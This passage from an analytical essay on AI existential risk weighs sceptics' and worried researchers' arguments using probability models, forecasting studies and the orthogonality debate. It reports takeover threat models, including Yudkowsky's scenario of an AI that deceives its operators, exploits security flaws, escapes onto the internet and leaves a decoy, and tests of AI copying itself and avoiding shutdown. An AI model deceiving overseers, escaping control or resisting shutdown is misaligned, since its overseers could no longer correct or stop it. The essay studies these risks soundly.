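Even where two views are compatible, one of them may reduce how much the other should worry a person. A little arithmetic shows by how much. Choose a date, such as 2060. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence arrives by then, and let *h* be the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if it does. Let *m* be the chance that lesser AI systems cause a catastrophe if it doesn't. Then:

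P(catastrophe) = *s*·*h* + (1 − *s*)·*m*

The last term is included because disaster may not require superintelligence. A central theme of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is that AI could threaten human survival without being superintelligent or even reaching human level. For this example, let *m* be 0.01.

Suppose a doubter and an enthusiast both put the risk of catastrophe without superintelligence at 1%. The doubter gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2060 and thinks that, if it arrives, the chance of catastrophe is about 50%. Her total risk of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.157, or about 16%. The enthusiast is 90% sure that superintelligence will arrive, but he thinks developers will almost certainly manage it well and puts the risk at 5% if it does. His total is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.046, or about 5%.

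The doubter thinks superintelligence is less likely to arrive, but her estimate of the overall risk is more than three times his. To match his estimate by lowering *s* alone, she would have to cut it from 30% to about 7%. Even someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible, but admits a 5% chance of being wrong, would put the overall risk at about 3.5% if she accepted the same conditional risk.

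These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured *s* or *h*. There is also a case against using single numbers. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. One in six is a reasonable answer if someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, and four in six is reasonable if they ask whether one could. CSET thinks uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, as it does with this die, so giving a pair of numbers may be more honest than giving one. A doubter who can only place *s* between 0.1 and 0.5, and *h* between 0.2 and 0.7, ends up with a total anywhere from about 3% to about 36%. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but it shows that doubt about the arrival of superintelligence doesn't by itself make the risk negligible.

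The estimated risk also depends on the date chosen. Suppose the same doubter thinks there is a 90% chance of superintelligence by 2200, with the conditional risk unchanged. Her estimate of the total risk over that longer period is about 45%. Someone with this kind of doubt about timing expects most of the danger to fall on a later generation.

### Whether the two numbers move together

The formula holds for any values, because *h* is by definition the risk once superintelligence has arrived. But lowering *s* while leaving *h* unchanged is questionable, because reasons to expect a late arrival may also be reasons to expect a safer or more dangerous one.

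A late arrival leaves more time for alignment research, laws and practice on weaker systems. If the doubter thinks people would use that time well, she should lower *h*. At *h* = 0.2 her total falls from 16% to about 7%, which is still more than the enthusiast's. The two would be equally worried if she lowered it to about 0.13. But governments and companies may see little reason to prepare for something they think is far away.

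But if superintelligence comes from a technique that nobody has yet invented, safety methods designed for language models may not work on it, and Byrnes's two years would leave little time to replace them. If this worry raised the doubter's *h* to 0.7, her total would be about 22%. So method doubt can make a person more afraid, although the extra years might compensate for the loss of the old methods.

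Impact doubt is the simplest case because it lowers *h* directly. Carlsmith's argument concerns AI that can outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as military strategy, engineering and persuasion. An impact doubter can grant that AI will do this and still deny that it will gain much power, because other people, other AI systems and institutions will obstruct it. He expects superintelligence as firmly as the enthusiast does but has little fear of it. If he sets *s* at 0.9 and *h* at 0.001, his total is about 0.2%, and roughly half of that comes from lesser systems.

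People who have thought hard about the subject disagree about whether faster progress would make AI more dangerous. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 participants considered whether an AI catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought it would be more likely, eight thought it would be less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that powerful AI is controllable, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was on the way.

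### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then considers how each premise could fail. The first fails if the science proves too hard (a "technical plateau") or if humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). The second fails if the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity ("alignment") or if people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems ("oversight").

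Humanity needs only one of the four to work. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the technical plateau fails, times the chance that the cultural plateau fails given that the technical one has, and so on for the other two. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each it is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the chance of destruction.

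The plateaus correspond to *s* and the other two stories to *h*. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, somebody thinks there is an 80% chance that a plateau will save humanity. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so to keep the total risk under 5%, this person must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work. A confident sceptic about AI's progress must therefore also be optimistic about safety to conclude that the danger is small.

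Their scheme has no equivalent of *m*. They count any system as extremely powerful if it could threaten humanity's survival, which would include millions of merely human-level AIs in charge of weapons and much of the economy. Their plateaus also distinguish two reasons for setting *s* low, which *s* itself does not. A person might think the problem is too hard, or she might expect governments to ban the research, and only the first is scepticism about AI.

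Cappelen and colleagues are thinking about the next few thousand years, which weakens most doubts about current technology. They accept that language models may never learn to plan, or may run out of human text to train on, but reply that such problems matter more over decades than over millennia. This is a good answer to someone who says superintelligence will never come. It is less useful to a government deciding what to do by 2035, because a delay of 50 years would be very good news for that government.

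Most debates about AI take humanity's survival for granted and consider what might go wrong. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a published reply to Cappelen and colleagues, welcomes their decision to start from humanity's destruction and look for ways it could be avoided. This reversal puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, as Cappelen and colleagues intend. But it doesn't provide evidence for any of the probabilities, and a critic could equally list the steps to destruction and demand a defence of each.

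### An experiment in disagreement

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why informed people give such different probabilities. They recruited 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Most of the concerned group were recruited on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks, each had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

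Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring. Both groups could describe the other side's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

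The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change somebody's mind about 2100. For each promising crux, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that reduction would come from concerned people becoming less worried if the group found no such ability.

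Questions about how capable AI would become did worse. Learning whether AI could solve new mathematical problems, or how well it could write code, would slightly widen the gap for the median pair. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, the mathematical results of 2026 should have done little to bring the two sides together. They may have been wrong, since people don't always react to a surprise as they said they would.

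Part of the result follows from arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or more, because that possibility alone would put today's estimate above 0.1%. The researchers also accept that they may have missed the best questions. The study can't show how common either view is, since it had only 22 participants, who were chosen because they disagreed.

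Both groups expected AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields to arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. If *s* stands for the arrival of that kind of AI, the two groups hardly differ on it. Dividing each group's chance of catastrophe by its *s* gives a rough upper limit for *h*, of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. Nearly all of the disagreement is then about how likely catastrophe is if such AI arrives. The calculation is crude, because the medians for the two questions may belong to different people, and because this AI is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. Rosenberg and colleagues list the time until AI is far beyond humans in every relevant field as one of the main disputes, so with a stricter definition some of the disagreement would be about *s*.

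The participants also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. In follow-up interviews and written comments, the sceptics said powerful AI could exist for centuries without taking charge because some important jobs might always need people, robots would improve more slowly than AI reasoning, and societies might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. Their doubt is impact doubt, since they were quite optimistic about what AI will be able to do.

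The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. Some involved deliberate misuse, so the figures cover much more than AI takeover. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### The same pattern on a podcast

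Public arguments show a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They split the argument for each conclusion into premises and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They then compared optimists and pessimists in pairs to find the premises on which they actually disagreed.

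Claims about current facts made up about 39% of the premises but only 19% of the underlying disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the disagreements, and causal claims made up another 40% of the disagreements. If the dispute were mainly about how good today's AI is, more of the disagreements should have been about current facts. Koçak and colleagues point out that the forecasting experiment led to much the same conclusion by a very different method. However, podcast guests are not a representative sample of opinion, and language models did most of the sorting. The researchers also analysed only what guests said, which may differ from what convinced them.

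The most common arguments on each side were often about different parts of the formula. Twelve pessimists argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, which is a claim about *h*. They could be right even if, as ten optimists argued, there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, since that claim is about *s*.

Some pairs do disagree about *h*. In separate interviews, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote the surveys of sceptics, agreed about the present state of the technology, and neither regarded extinction as acceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with good AI systems available to contain the bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and rewriting themselves, and he thinks a single failure could leave no chance to recover.

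## Whether doubt about language models removes the danger

People who think language models are a dead end often conclude that they can stop worrying about superintelligence. In 2023 the economics blogger Noah Smith, who describes himself as very "anti-doomer", published a post called *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*. He admitted in it that Yudkowsky was not warning about the exact products then on sale. Written out in full, the inference from one belief to the other has three premises:

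1. Language models will not become AGI.
2. No other route to AGI is near.
3. A danger that isn't near is not worth worrying about now.
4. So superintelligence is not worth worrying about now.

The first premise is method doubt, which the results of 2026 have weakened but not refuted. Even if it is true, the conclusion also needs the other two premises, which people often leave out when they make the argument in public.

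### A worry older than language models

Byrnes wrote *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* in 2023 partly because it annoyed him that people mistook doubt about language models for a reason to dismiss the danger. Turing, Wiener and Good worried about intelligent machines decades before anyone trained a language model, and most of what people had written about the danger by 2023 doesn't depend on one. MIRI's argument, for instance, is about a system that is very good at pursuing long-term goals and has the wrong ones, whether or not it learned by predicting text. If language models can't become such a system, the argument still applies to whatever people build next.

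One of Byrnes's examples is an essay by the writer Venkatesh Rao, who argued that a language model trained on internet text won't become a powerful agent, though an AI with a robot body might. Rao treated this as a refutation of the whole worry about dangerous AI. Byrnes doubts that AI needs a robot body, but he argues that if it did, people would obviously build AI systems with robot bodies sooner or later, and somebody would still have to work out whether those were dangerous.

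Byrnes made a similar complaint about Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer". He thought she should have chosen a different title, since she accepted the danger and disputed only its timing and source. A reader who shared the essay on a forum, in *Sarah Constantin: "Why I am Not An AI Doomer"*, said she expected AGI that acts on its own goals to be more than ten years away. That could mean 11 years or 200, and the title is hard to defend if it means 11.

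Newport may have misread Yudkowsky because of the same confusion. When Klein asked about critics who thought AI progress was stalling, Yudkowsky joked about telling "Johnny-come-lately kids" to get off his lawn. Newport took him to mean that only the original believers may join the discussion. In a comment under Newport's essay, Byrnes said Yudkowsky was instead talking about people who had only recently heard of AI and assumed that language models were the only kind. Such people think superintelligence must be impossible if language models can't reach it, whereas Yudkowsky expects researchers to look for another method that can.

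Byrnes also blames his own side. He thinks Yudkowsky is nearly sure that AI will kill everyone but much less sure that a language model will do it, and that people with this view should say so more clearly. In 2023 he noticed that many safety researchers, when asked directly, gave a probability of 50% or more to AGI coming from something quite different from a language model, but talked and planned as if it would be one. They may have had a good reason, since a danger from existing technology would be more urgent and easier to work on. But the public could easily conclude from listening to them that the claim that AI is dangerous was the same as the claim that language models are.

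Byrnes wrote that he would feel slightly less worried if he believed that simply making language models bigger would lead to transformative AI, so his doubt about this method adds to his fear.

### Ruthenis's forecast

Thane Ruthenis, who works on alignment, strongly doubts language models but fears their successor even more strongly. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he predicted that none of the known ways of improving AI would lead to AGI. He expected language models to do very well on problems like those in their training data, fail on others, and be useful tools in particular niches by the 2030s. Somebody would eventually find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, which might be a slight change to the design of language models or something completely new. "By default, everyone will die in <1 year after that," he wrote. He called this outlook "fairly optimistic", and his rough guess for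 the whole wait was 5 to 15 years.

Ruthenis had explained in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) why he expects such a sudden change. He thought language models were safe because they couldn't make hidden plans and steer the world towards a goal over a long period. But he thought the same inability kept them from making great discoveries on their own, so a researcher who overcame it would also remove the protection. He imagined an engineer who correctly concludes that current systems won't plot against anyone, and later finds a small change that makes them far more capable. The engineer still thinks of the result as a language model and never asks whether the earlier conclusion applies to it.

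Ruthenis had not expected longer chains of reasoning to lead to AI "solving" mathematics, and he wrote that if it happened, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. He didn't define what would count as solving it, but the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 is much closer than Ruthenis thought language models would get, even though Alpöge guided Claude's work on it. If Ruthenis was wrong about language models, that gives him no reason to be less afraid. AGI may come sooner than he predicted, and if great ability and the capacity for hidden plans really do go together, models that help to prove famous theorems are less obviously harmless than the ones he was writing about.

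### How soon another approach might arrive

A reader commenting under *the basic argument for ai safety* argued that no other route to AGI is near. The reader considered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, the only major innovation of the past decade, and saw nearly everything since as small improvements and larger scale. The reader therefore thought a groundbreaking new design for AGI was unlikely.

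The numbers support a weaker conclusion. If major innovations arrive at random, once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 63%. Most of them presumably won't lead to AGI. If one in five would, the chance of at least one that leads to AGI is about 18% over ten years and 33% over twenty.

Constantin had a different reason for thinking other routes were far off, but she gave it up in *Rethinking AI*, where she wrote that she no longer stood by her 2023 essay as written. She had assumed that trying an unfashionable approach would be "career suicide" for a researcher, that nobody would fund it, and that robots trained with AI made no business sense. Then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, co-founded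 a company to build AGI. She concluded that she had misunderstood markets. Most people may be lazy and conventional, but a very large prize selects for those who aren't. She now expects the industry to create "bona fide 'minds'" sooner or later, and anyone with a halfway credible plan for a better method to get the chance to try it.

Constantin still thinks that mastery of the physical world has to come from experiments in it, and that the models of the time lacked some kind of agency that people and other mammals have. She raised her estimate of the chance that AGI arrives, but she became less sure how dangerous it would be. In 2023 she had granted that AGI would kill everyone by default. In the later essay she wrote that she didn't know what to expect after AGI and hadn't thought about it seriously, and that she still wasn't worried on an emotional level.

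In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how long the missing approach might take to arrive. He asks how different from language models it would have to be, and answers by looking at how far back the two would share an ancestor. Today's chatbots all descend from the transformer of 2017. The transformer came out of modern deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which he dates to 2010, and deep learning came out of the first neural networks of the 1950s. LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model, so in his view the field went wrong around 2017. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

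Alexander then applies a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, according to which a thing that has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, sets out the mathematics and connects it to an argument by the astrophysicist Richard Gott. Let *a* be the present age of an approach and *T* the total time it will last before a successor arrives. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period, the fraction that has already passed, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The successor arrives within the next *t* years if *T* is no more than *a* + *t*, which means that *a*/*T* is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is:

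P(successor within *t* years) = 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*)

The probability is one half when *t* equals *a*, so the median wait is as long as the approach has already lasted, and one quarter when *t* equals *a*/3. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important successor is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For deep learning, which is 16 years old, the figures are 16 years and about five. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to reach AGI think it will take about three to five years.

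He did the calculation only for those two cases. The table adds a shallower one and a deeper one. The most recent landmark on his list is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| The missing idea is as important as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% | 91% |
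| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% | 69% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% | 56% |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 years | 23 years | 70 years | 13% | 22% |

The answer depends heavily on the choice of row. If AGI needs an idea as deep as the neural network, the median wait is a lifetime, and the doubter can reasonably expect to die before it arrives. Alexander thinks AGI is unlikely to need such an idea, because the brain is already a network of neurons. Byrnes points out that the brain's networks are not "deep" in the engineers' sense, and he thinks the most likely route to AGI lies outside deep learning. That puts him in the deep-learning row or below it.

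A doubter who can't choose between the last three rows could weight them equally. The chance would then be about 35% over ten years and 49% over twenty, which is far too high to be safe.

### What the calculation assumes

Some of the rule's predictions have been correct. Gott used it at the Berlin Wall in 1969 to predict that the wall would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. In 1993 he applied it to the 44 plays then running on Broadway. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the 95% range he had given.

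But Gott's argument applies only to someone who, in Ord's words, knows "exactly nothing" except the thing's age. The restriction matters because the rule gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, and a one-year-old an even chance of dying within the year. These errors balance across people of all ages, so the method is well calibrated, but it is terrible at predicting any particular person's lifespan. Alexander accepts the restriction. In a companion post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends the rule for "conditions of true ignorance" and admits that he doesn't know what its mathematical assumption means for AI.

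People do know some things about AI research, such as how long earlier gaps between breakthroughs lasted. On Alexander's own list, 43 years passed between the multi-layer network of 1967 and modern deep learning, and only seven between deep learning and the transformer. Also, 2026 is not a random moment in the field's history. People are asking about the next breakthrough because the last few were so successful.

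Ord also derives the formula in a way that suits research better. Suppose that the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, *k*, but nobody knows how large *k* is, and every value from zero up to some maximum *K* seems equally likely. For a known *k*, the chance of waiting more than *t* years is *e*^(−*kt*). The average over all possible values of *k* is (1 − *e*^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*), which for long waits is close to 1/(*Kt*). After *a* years without a breakthrough, the chance of one in the next *t* years is therefore about *t*/(*a* + *t*), as before. Each year without a breakthrough is evidence that *k* is small, so the expected wait grows. This derivation doesn't assume that today is a random date, but it does assume that people know very little about *k*.

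Both versions assume that the successor will come eventually, because *t*/(*a* + *t*) approaches 100% as *t* grows. A possibility doubter won't accept this assumption.

The most serious gap in the argument is that the next big idea may not be the one that leads to AGI. The formula estimates when researchers will find something as important as the transformer, and Alexander treats that as the date of AGI for anyone who thinks AGI is one such idea away. But a doubter may think AGI is three ideas away, or that most big ideas don't lead to it. If the next such breakthrough had a one-in-five chance of leading to AGI, the 53% chance of AGI in the coming decade would fall to about 11%, plus a little for any later breakthroughs that decade.

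Alexander answers two other objections. One is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones should take longer. He replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, which tends to keep the gaps between ideas roughly constant. AI research has also grown at an unprecedented rate and will soon have AI systems helping, so he expects the wait to be shorter than the formula predicts. The other objection is that a new idea takes years to become useful, as the transformer did between 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022. Alexander thinks most of those five years were spent on scaling up, which companies now have the computing power to do quickly.

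The reply about the number of researchers is weaker than it looks, because he also says that the leading companies won't risk a new approach while language models keep improving. If so, many of the researchers he counts aren't looking for one. He expects them to start as soon as progress stalls, and to try existing ideas. Constantin's observations about funding suggest that some won't wait that long.

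### Fences for a Tyrannosaurus

Newport ended his story about the dinosaur lecture by saying he would worry about paddocks "once you convince me we're actually close to cloning dinosaurs". He called it a sleight of hand to argue that an AI slightly smarter than people would build a smarter one, and so on, without explaining how anyone would build the first one.

Byrnes, the reader who answered Newport with a different dinosaur story, spent much of his reply on what "close" means. He gave Newport three positions to choose from. If Newport thinks superintelligence is impossible, like time travel, he should say so. If he thinks it is possible but is overwhelmingly confident that it is more than 20 years away, he should say that, and Byrnes would call him far too confident. Byrnes named several experts who doubt language models but still consider superintelligence plausible or even likely within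 20 years, including LeCun, Sutton and François Chollet, who created the ARC tests. If Newport thinks it might or might not arrive within 20 years, he shouldn't be puzzled that people talk about it, since they routinely plan 20 years ahead for retirement and discuss what climate change may do in 2100.

Newport has never given a date, so it is hard to tell which of the three he would pick.

The assumptions in each dinosaur story determine its conclusion. Newport's audience laughs because, as far as they know, nobody is about to clone a dinosaur. In Byrnes's version, almost everyone agrees that the cloning will eventually succeed, and some of the field's most respected founders think it could lead to human extinction. His version is closer to the situation with AI, because companies are spending enormous sums on it and some of the field's pioneers have warned of extinction.

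However, money and expertise don't guarantee success. Another reader pointed out to Byrnes that people have long said fusion power is 15 years away, and that people in the 2010s expected self-driving cars to spread much faster than they did. The reader also thought forecasts from experts who don't believe in language models rest mainly on "vibes". This is a fair criticism, since nobody can say when an unknown idea will turn up. But it applies equally to anyone who is sure the idea is decades away.

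A third reader objected that there was no proof superintelligence would ever happen. Byrnes replied that there is also no proof that a heater next to the curtains will start a fire, and people still move the heater. He thought a 50% chance of superintelligence within 20 years was reasonable, and that people could sensibly say 20% or 80%. But he wouldn't accept 95% confidence that it was more than 20 years away.

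The threshold for paying attention may be much lower than 50%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within ten years, a technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. The most pessimistic row of the table gives 13% over ten years, and if only one in five such ideas led to AGI, the figure would still be between 2% and 3%. Where to set the threshold is a matter of judgement, and Newport would point to the "real problems" that compete for the same attention. But the 1% argument does show that doubters need to be extremely confident before doubt alone justifies ignoring the subject.

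### Planning for a machine nobody has designed

A sceptic can accept all these probabilities and still think that safety work should wait. Nobody knows how a future AGI will learn, what it will be good at or how it will fail, so anyone who designs protections for it now is guessing. Littman made this point with his comparison to airbags and cars. Method doubt strengthens this objection, because it implies that the only advanced systems researchers can experiment on are the wrong kind. In 2023 Byrnes himself thought much of the discussion about aligning chatbots might prove irrelevant to AGI.

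Ruthenis went further, claiming that current systems provide almost no relevant data, and readers pushed back. One argued in the comments under his essay that researchers could learn a good deal from careful experiments on today's models. The reader added that an AI doesn't need to be cleverer than people to help, since a well-aligned system with human abilities, running cheaply at 100 times human speed, could outdo all existing alignment research within a year. Ruthenis conceded that his title had gone too far but stood by most of the argument. The point about speed is little comfort to a firm method doubter, who doesn't expect language models to become that good.

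Byrnes gave his own answer in 2024, in an open reply to Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher who had co-founded two brain-inspired AI companies. George also doubts language models. He compares them to airships and his own research to the Wright brothers' work on the aeroplane, because he expects his approach to overtake language models eventually, though it performs far worse for now. He is relaxed about safety because he expects AGI to develop gradually, so that people can deal with problems as they arise.

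Byrnes replied that the design is already partly known. He and George both expect AGI to work somewhat like the human cortex, learning a model of the world and using it to make plans. Researchers already understand such systems in outline, and nothing in that outline produces kindness by itself. If the designers of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, made every reward zero, it would make random moves for ever and never start helping the ghosts in Pac-Man. Somebody therefore has to work out which rewards would give an AGI good motives. Byrnes thinks people's basic drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, so even a complete understanding of the cortex wouldn't show which rewards to use. He wants researchers to solve the problem of motives before they work out the learning method.

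This work is more than guesswork, but it is a bet on one design, and some of it will be wasted if Byrnes is wrong about the brain. He wrote in 2023 that he seemed to be the only full-time researcher in his field who considered a route outside deep learning the most likely.

Byrnes also replies to George that waiting for a new method to look dangerous may leave too little time to respond. Few people pay attention to a new method while it performs worse than language models, as George's own method does. By the time it is impressive enough to alarm anyone, most of the research may be finished. Companies could then move it onto the chips and software they had built for language models, and Byrnes guesses that training would take months rather than years. He thinks a permanent loss of control could come a couple of years after the first obvious problems, or even at the same time. People also do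 not always respond well to a warning. Byrnes gives the example of Covid-19, when the American government prevented scientists from testing people for the virus.

Other safety researchers expect more warning than that. Early versions of a new method would probably be inefficient and need huge amounts of computing power, and companies could combine them with language models, so abilities would rise in steps. Chess and Go programs took many years to improve from ordinary players' level to champions'. If AGI develops in the same way, researchers will have weaker versions to experiment on, and George's plan to adapt along the way looks more sensible. But one researcher who makes this argument expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, which is not long to solve a problem that Byrnes fears may be as hard to solve as cancer.

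## Whether an unreliable system can be dangerous

Byrnes and Ruthenis expect the danger to come from AI that works much better than today's. Other people find this danger hard to believe because the AI they use makes silly mistakes, and so does the machine in the best-known story about takeover. In that story, somebody tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything, including people, into paperclips. A machine clever enough to do this should have understood that nobody wanted it to. In 2012, Yampolskiy discussed this puzzle as the "singularity paradox", in which people fear machines that are superintelligent yet too dumb to have common sense.

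### Andreessen's charge

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar complaint on the Lex Fridman podcast. Koçak and colleagues used language models to reconstruct his reasoning. According to the reconstruction, he thinks people who warn of extinction imagine an AI that could destroy the world but is so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule would derail it. He thinks this contradiction keeps their argument from being sound science. He also objects that they make no testable predictions, and concludes that their warnings are unfounded speculation. The wording is the models', not Andreessen's, but two doctoral students checked 200 of the study's reconstructions and accepted 196 without reservation.

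The study compares this with an argument Yudkowsky made on the same podcast. In his scenario, a misaligned AI deceives its operators, finds security flaws and escapes onto the internet. It then improves itself unobserved, leaving a decoy behind so that nobody looks for it. The AI's goal is wrong, but it doesn't misunderstand anything at any point, and it may know perfectly well what its developers wanted.

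People can understand an aim without sharing it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what legislators meant a rule to achieve and still use it to achieve the opposite. MIRI fears that training could likewise produce an AI that understands its developers' aims but doesn't share them. If that happened, the developers would have made the stupid mistake, and the AI's own reasoning could be faultless.

Andreessen's charge does count against the cruder warning that a machine will destroy the world by taking an instruction too literally. That warning has become less believable because today's language models usually respond to what a user means, including much that the user leaves unsaid.

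### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) give a more careful version of the charge. They reduce the argument for extinction risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid.

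They argue that escaping human control takes general intelligence, the kind people have, but that orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. They then test whether either meaning of "intelligence" works in both premises.

General intelligence seems to include the ability to think about one's goals and change them. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life, so a mind far better than a person's should be able to do the same. Chess programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, but they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare the ordinary program to a foot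 soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and the dangerous one to a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is. They ask why a machine that can reconsider so much would not also question its own goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary successor to the Go program AlphaGo. In the usual warnings, such a machine could work out that it might rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. Yet it apparently could never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. This limit on its reasoning seems arbitrary to them.

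The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine could consider any thought a human can, but wouldn't have to accept it. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If the machine takes "better" to mean "wins more games of Go", then it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking one when both lead to the same number of wins. Häggström thinks the machine would probably respond "Yes, but so what" if told that killing everyone is wrong in another sense, such as breaking the Ten Commandments.

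Häggström also explains why a machine that reflects on its goal would usually keep it. The machine can compare goals only by the standard of its present one. If that goal is to make paperclips, it will choose whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it has. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

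This answers the complaint that the line is arbitrary, but only for a machine with a fixed final goal. People don't obviously have one, and nobody has shown that language models have one. Häggström admits that his reasoning here is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

### What remains of the charge

Häggström accepts that the charge would succeed if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. A superintelligent paperclip maker would then give up paperclips. Häggström is sceptical and calls the combination a "tall order".

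Only great confidence in these claims would remove the danger. Suppose someone gives the first claim a 50% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three hold is then 0.5³, or 12.5%. If she had put the conditional risk at 50% without considering this possibility, she should lower it to about 44%. Even that reduction assumes the true morality would spare humanity. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a morality that demands as much pleasure as possible. A machine that obeyed it might dismantle human brains, because the same matter could be rearranged to produce more pleasure.

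A more modest objection is stronger. The orthogonality thesis is only that a very intelligent system *could* have almost any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people slide from this possibility to the claim that hostile AI is likely, and so may give work on AI too high a priority. Bostrom's original arguments show that intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine will be kind, but not how often training would produce an unkind one. That depends on how developers train AI and how well they can check the results, so philosophical argument alone can't establish it.

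### Mediocre AI with too much access

Müller and Cannon grant that very capable instrumental AI could do great damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. One can also argue that AI doesn't have to be very capable to do such damage.

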